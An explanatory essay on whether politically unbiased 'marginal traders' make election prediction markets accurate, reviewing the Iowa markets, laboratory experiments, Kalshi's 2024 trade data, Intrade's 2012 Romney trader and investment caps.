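Traders could produce the pattern on ordinary days without any skill at recognizing news. When buyers accept the waiting asks, the price rises, and the traders who posted those asks have sold. Anyone who regularly posts limit orders will therefore tend to trade against the price, even without following the news. Trading with the price on news days would be better evidence of skill, but there were only four such days. If each direction were equally likely, a trader would trade with the price on at least three of the four days 31 percent of the time by chance.

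### Did they cause the accurate price?

Even if the marginal traders were unbiased, they may not have made the price accurate, because the definition counts traders as marginal for posting orders near the existing price. Somebody with no opinion about the election could qualify within three days by checking the last trade each evening and posting a bid one cent below it.

In their 1999 survey, Forsythe and colleagues concede that they have "no direct test" of the hypothesis because of the way the election markets worked. A direct test would require changing who takes part, or how biased they are, and then observing the price. If Berg and colleagues are right that new traders' money spoiled the final forecast in 1996, something like this happened by accident that year. In that case, the established traders either didn't see the error or couldn't afford to correct it.

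### Pricing mistakes in the 1992 market

In *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), Kenneth Oliven and Thomas Rietz instead counted mistakes that no belief about the election could justify. They studied the 1992 presidential vote-share market, which had 1,102 traders. From mid-July it had two contracts, one on Bush and one on Bill Clinton. The pair always paid $1, so traders could make any trade in two ways.

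Suppose the best bid for Bush is 50 cents and the lowest ask for Clinton is 40 cents. A trader who wants to get rid of a Bush contract can sell it for 50 cents, or buy a Clinton contract for 40 cents and redeem the pair for $1, which leaves 60 cents. A trader who accepts the 50-cent bid therefore gets 10 cents less. Oliven and Rietz called this a price-taking violation.

A market-making violation occurs when a trader posts an offer that gives others a risk-free profit. If a trader asks 50 cents for a Bush contract while Clinton is on sale for 40, anyone else can buy both for 90 cents and redeem them for $1, making 10 cents. The trader could instead have bought the Clinton contract and redeemed the pair, netting 60 cents at once.

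According to Gruca and Rietz, the published study found violations in 37.7 percent of price-taking orders and 5.39 percent of market-making orders. The 1999 survey, which used an earlier version of the study, gives 34.4 and 5.80 percent. It also reports average losses of about 10 cents per price-taking violation and 7 cents per market-making violation. Traders therefore made mistakes about six or seven times as often when they accepted prices as when they posted them.

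Experienced, educated and financially knowledgeable traders made fewer mistakes, but whether a trader posted a price or accepted one appeared to matter most. Men and more experienced and educated traders were more likely to post prices. Oliven and Rietz concluded that prices can be efficient despite many irrational traders, because the traders who set them are more careful.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in care, because a careless trader is more likely to commit a violation when accepting a price than when posting one. Suppose the best bid for Bush is 50 cents and the lowest ask is 54, while the best bid for Clinton is 48. A trader could get a Bush contract for 52 cents by buying a pair for $1 and selling the Clinton contract. Someone who ignores Clinton and accepts the 54-cent ask therefore commits a violation by paying 2 cents too much, while someone who also ignores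 Clinton but posts a 51-cent bid for Bush does not commit one.

Gruca and Rietz repeated the analysis for the 2020 market and found a similar pattern. They found that 39.65 percent of market orders were at a worse price than necessary, while 4.08 percent of market-making orders were violations by the 2004 definition. They also examined individual traders, which the earlier study had not done. Of the 211 people who posted a new best bid, 125 did so at least once at a price that offered someone else a guaranteed profit. Most active traders placed both rational and irrational orders.

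This finding weakens the idea that a careful minority trades against a careless majority. The error rates are for two roles, posting offers and accepting them, and the same person can patiently post an offer and later hastily accept a bad one. Prices can still be more accurate if people are more careful when they post offers. In 2020, the limit orders that other traders accepted were on average more rational and more profitable than other completed orders.

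Traders who make few mistakes may still be politically biased, because Oliven and Rietz deliberately counted only choices that are mistakes whatever the trader believes. A devoted Bush supporter who expects a landslide but always buys Bush contracts the cheapest way would have a perfect record on this test.

In the 2020 market, a single computerized trader took virtually every opportunity for risk-free profit, often within seconds, and earned $186.52. Its trades kept the combined price of the Trump and Biden contracts very close to $1 and required no political judgment. But this kind of trading can't correct a price that favors the wrong candidate, because the two prices add up to $1 whether Trump is at 60 cents and Biden at 40 or the reverse.

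## Tests in laboratory markets and on larger exchanges

The organizers of an election market don't control who joins or which candidate the traders want to win. In a laboratory market, experimenters can decide what each certificate is worth and which outcome traders should hope for. Forsythe and colleagues ran one such laboratory session for their 1999 survey.

### A market where everyone wanted the same outcome

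Ten people traded two certificates, Blue and Green, over 15 periods of five to seven minutes. At the end of each period, a random draw made one certificate worth 1,000 francs (the experiment's currency, equal to 50 cents) and the other worthless. Everyone knew that Blue had a 0.3 chance of paying and Green a 0.7 chance, so fair prices were 300 and 700 francs.

The experimenters then offered prizes that gave traders a reason to hope for a particular outcome. The first period had no prize. In the second, every trader would receive an extra $2 if Blue paid, and in the third, if Green paid. This three-period cycle ran five times. The prize did not depend on how anyone traded, and each trader knew only about their own prize.

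A trader who cares only about average winnings should ignore the prize, since it doesn't change the draw. A cautious trader should hedge by buying the other certificate, which would raise its price. Wishful thinking would instead raise the price of the favored certificate.

The favored certificate's average price rose in nine of ten comparisons with the last period without a prize. The survey reports an average gain of 85 francs in those nine cases and a drop of 22 in the tenth. The averages over the whole session show smaller changes:

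| Prize | Blue price (francs) | Green price (francs) | Implied chance of Blue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 438 | 849 | 34.0 |
| If Blue pays | 485 | 876 | 35.7 |
| If Green pays | 454 | 899 | 33.5 |

The last column divides the Blue price by the sum of the two prices. A prize on Blue raised the implied chance of Blue by less than two percentage points, because the price of Green also rose. By this measure, the favored certificate gained in only six of the ten comparisons. Forsythe and colleagues think it fairer to compare Blue-prize periods directly with Green-prize periods. In that comparison, relative prices moved as wishful thinking predicts in eight of nine cases.

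In an election market, supporters of opposing candidates have opposing biases, and neutral traders can sell to both sides. In this experiment, all ten traders had the same prize, so there was no opposing or neutral group to correct the price. The result is equally consistent with the marginal trader hypothesis and with the idea that opposing biases cancel out. A session that gave the prize to eight traders and left two neutral would come closer to testing the hypothesis.

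These traders were also unusually bad at correcting prices. The two certificates together were worth exactly 1,000 francs, but their prices usually added up to between 1,200 and 1,300. On 140 occasions, the bids for both certificates added up to more than 1,000 francs, which offered anyone a sure profit averaging 275 francs. In this session and three similar ones, only one person took such a profit, and only once. The experiment, with one session, ten people and one shared preference at a time, shows that hope can move a price, but not how much it would do so among more alert traders.

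### Later experiments

Blackwell and Pickford (2011), in *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many?*, asked students to predict their class's average exam score without a market. The predictions were about as accurate as Iowa's prices, and students who predicted well on one task did not tend to predict well on another. A crowd can therefore forecast well without a skilled minority, although an exam, unlike an election, has no rival camps of supporters.

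McManus and Blackwell (2011), in *An Exploration of Market Efficiency and the Marginal Trader Hypothesis*, gave between a third and a half of the traders a hint that ruled out one of an asset's three possible values. In two of the three sessions, prices settled near the middle value regardless of the true value, and in the other session they were far too low. The researchers call the test inconclusive, partly because their students had little trading experience.

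Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, studied assets that pay only if a particular event occurs, as winner-takes-all contracts do. They gave each of 12 traders part of the information needed to identify the event. In the last five of ten rounds, the asset that paid had the highest final price in 29 of 35 markets, although 29 percent of the traders' guesses after trading about which event had occurred were wrong.

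This is good evidence that a price can be right when many traders are wrong, but the evidence about which traders made it right is weaker. Choo and colleagues classed 24 percent of the traders as experts because they guessed correctly in at least nine of ten rounds. But traders guessed after the market closed, so someone could qualify by inferring the answer from the final prices. The experts' purchases were only slightly more likely than other traders' to keep the price moving in the right direction. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one event, so it tests how markets perform when traders are uninformed rather than biased.

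### Kalshi's 2024 election markets

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the American government, listed its first election contracts on October 4, 2024. By election day, traders had bought $338 million of them. Crane and Strumpf obtained anonymized records of the trades.

The traders were not representative of the electorate. Men made up 86 percent of them, and half were under 30. The money came mainly from Democratic areas, even though men favored Trump by 55 to 43 percent and so might be expected to inflate his price. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader's zip code gave Trump only 28 percent of the two-party vote.

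Kalshi's data did not include party membership, so the researchers used the vote in each trader's zip code. A trader from a zip code that voted 80 to 20 for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. The researchers compared the share of its money that each group put on Republican outcomes. A positive gap means people from Republican areas bet a larger share on Republicans.

| Number of trades | Share of traders (%) | Share of volume (%) | Gap, weighted by money (points) | Gap, each trader counted once (points) |
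|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 2–10 | 57.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 11–100 | 24.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Over 100 | 5.3 | 93.3 | −0.2 | 5.6 |

When weighted by money, the gap disappears among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93 percent of the volume. The most active 0.2 percent of traders, with more than 5,000 trades each, accounted for 79 percent of the volume.

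The gaps among casual traders look small because most zip codes are politically mixed. Crane and Strumpf therefore also compared zip codes that voted more than 75 percent Republican with those that voted less than 25 percent Republican. Between these two groups, the money-weighted gap was 31 points among users with one trade, 37 points among those with two to ten trades, and −2.5 points among those with more than 100.

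One-trade users put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris and lost 56 cents for every dollar they traded. Politics is only part of the explanation. Even when the researchers gave more weight to one-trade users from Republican areas, only 32 percent of the money was on Republican outcomes. Price may also have mattered, because Harris contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month and casual bettors often overpay for underdogs. As a group, one-trade users forecast poorly, but it is unclear from the data how many were simply betting on the candidate they supported.

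### How direct is the confirmation?

Crane and Strumpf say their study is the first to directly confirm the marginal trader hypothesis in a large election market. Their results show that Kalshi's price did not simply reflect the politics of the places its money came from, but this evidence is not enough to support their larger claim.

The last column of the table does not fit the hypothesis well. When each person counts once, heavy traders still leaned toward their home area's party by 5.6 points, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance (t = 20). Crane and Strumpf reply that only money moves prices, so only the money-weighted gap is relevant. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on a few hundred very large accounts, which makes the estimate imprecise. The money-weighted gap of −2.5 points in the one-sided zip codes has a standard error of about 6, so the data are consistent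 with a true gap of nearly ten points in the expected direction.

About four fifths of the heavy traders' volume came from people who bought substantial amounts on both sides of the presidential race, and these people showed no partisan gap. Many were probably supplying offers to other traders and profiting from small price differences. Such traders' holdings depend on what others want to sell, so they reveal little about the traders' beliefs. Heavy traders who mostly backed one side had a gap of 4.8 points, or about 20 points in the one-sided zip codes, so frequent trading did not by itself remove the political lean.

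In data from PredictIt, another exchange, the share of traders registered as Republicans closely followed the local vote. This supports using zip codes to estimate the average politics of thousands of traders. Zip codes are less reliable for a few hundred unusual traders, since a Trump supporter who trades from Manhattan is counted mostly as a Democrat.

Crane and Strumpf identify heavy traders by counting trades, whereas the 1992 paper defined marginal traders as people who posted offers near the market price. Someone who accepts thousands of offers but posts none would be a heavy trader on Kalshi but not a marginal trader in Iowa.

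Kalshi's price closely followed prices on Polymarket, an offshore exchange, and on the British exchange Betfair, so it may have originated outside Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether it did. If Kalshi's heavy traders were copying Polymarket, their neutrality explains why Kalshi's price matched Polymarket's, but not why Polymarket's price was accurate.

The evidence of accuracy comes from a single election. Over the last month, Kalshi gave Trump an average chance of about 57 percent, while the main poll-based models gave him 50 or 51. Crane and Strumpf score forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if Trump wins and 0 if he loses, so lower is better. A steady forecast of 57 percent scores:

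if Trump wins: (1 − 0.57)² = 0.185

if Harris wins: (0 − 0.57)² = 0.325

A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whichever candidate wins. Kalshi scored 0.185, and the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. If a small swing in a few states had elected Harris, the models would have scored better than Kalshi with the same forecasts.

Kalshi also beat the models in the seven closest states and beat or roughly matched them in 19 Senate races, but those results partly depend on the same national swing. It did worse than the FiveThirtyEight model in 24 House districts, where its contracts had been open for only six days and had attracted $236,000. This fits the view that a market needs enough money to be accurate, though the sample is small.

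### When a few traders move the price

In April 2026, Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung reported on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and classed about 3 percent of them as skilled. The marginal trader hypothesis holds that a few traders drive prices and that those traders are politically unbiased. Their study bears on the first claim but doesn't test the second.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined all of the nearly 300,000 transactions made over two years in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. They point out that prices lean toward the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who are not necessarily the best informed.

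One Intrade trader made more than a third of all bets on a Mitt Romney victory and lost almost $7 million. On election day, this trader's standing offers were so large that Intrade's price barely moved for several hours, while Betfair's moved sharply. The offers disappeared just as voting ended in Colorado, and Intrade's price jumped to match Betfair's. Rothschild and Sethi suspect the trader was trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier than it was, although they can't establish a motive from the trading records.

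This trader made 22,738 trades, and about 73 percent of the trader's volume came from offers that other people accepted. The trader would have belonged to Kalshi's most active group and would almost certainly have met the 1992 definition of a marginal trader. So neither definition guarantees that the people who set prices are neutral or well informed.

Other traders did bet heavily against Romney. One risked $2.1 million, mostly on Barack Obama, and made $867,059. Even so, Obama's price stayed five to ten points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for the last few months. To profit from the difference, a trader had to deposit money on both exchanges and deal in two currencies. Rothschild and Sethi still judge Intrade's forecasts accurate overall, so the distortion was limited.

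They also found that 87 percent of Intrade's traders never switched sides, and they consider wishful thinking a plausible reason. This figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because more than half of the traders made fewer than ten trades, and 12 percent made only one and so could not have switched. A trader who concluded without bias that Obama was underpriced would also have stayed on one side.

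### What investment limits do

If politically neutral traders keep prices accurate by committing far more money than everyone else, as Crane and Strumpf propose, a cap on investment should make the market more exposed to its traders' political biases.

PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, offers a partial check. Crane and Strumpf knew the party registration of some traders in its 2016 presidential market, so they did not need to infer party from zip codes. Registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump, compared with 36 percent for registered Democrats.

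PredictIt's 22-point gap is much larger than any money-weighted gap in the Kalshi table, but the two measures aren't comparable, because using zip codes dilutes the Kalshi gap. The gaps for Kalshi's casual traders were about five times larger in the one-sided zip codes. Scaling Kalshi's overall money-weighted gap of 0.6 points by the same factor gives about 3 points, still far below 22. So the contrast is probably real, but the cap may not be the cause. The PredictIt figure comes from 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans in a different election, and it covers a whole campaign instead of the last month. PredictIt also attracted people with a strong interest in politics.

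In 2024, PredictIt gave Trump an average 53 percent chance of winning over the final month, compared with 57 to 60 percent on exchanges without such a cap. Its score of 0.219 was worse than those exchanges' scores but better than the poll-based models'. This fits the prediction too, but again the ranking depends on who won.

Stakes are even lower on Manifold, where people trade with play money. An October 2026 analysis found that prices there overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

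Iowa's limit of $500 covers a trader's whole investment, so it is tighter than PredictIt's. If Crane and Strumpf are right about why Kalshi worked, their explanation can't easily account for Iowa's good early record, because no group of Iowa traders could outweigh the rest as Kalshi's heaviest traders did. Another factor, such as roughly balanced camps of traders, would have to explain more of that record. The limit was not what kept any group from outweighing the rest in 1988, when the largest investment was only $420.

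A cap also restricts some kinds of trading much more than others. One Intrade trader made 4,340 trades without ever having more than $415 at risk, by quickly offsetting each position with another. Someone could trade in much the same way within Iowa's limit, keeping the prices of related contracts consistent and posting offers near the going price. The limit mainly affects traders who think the price is wrong and want to hold a large position until the election. On Intrade, it would have excluded both the trader who lost nearly $7 million on Romney and the one who risked $2.1 million on the other side.
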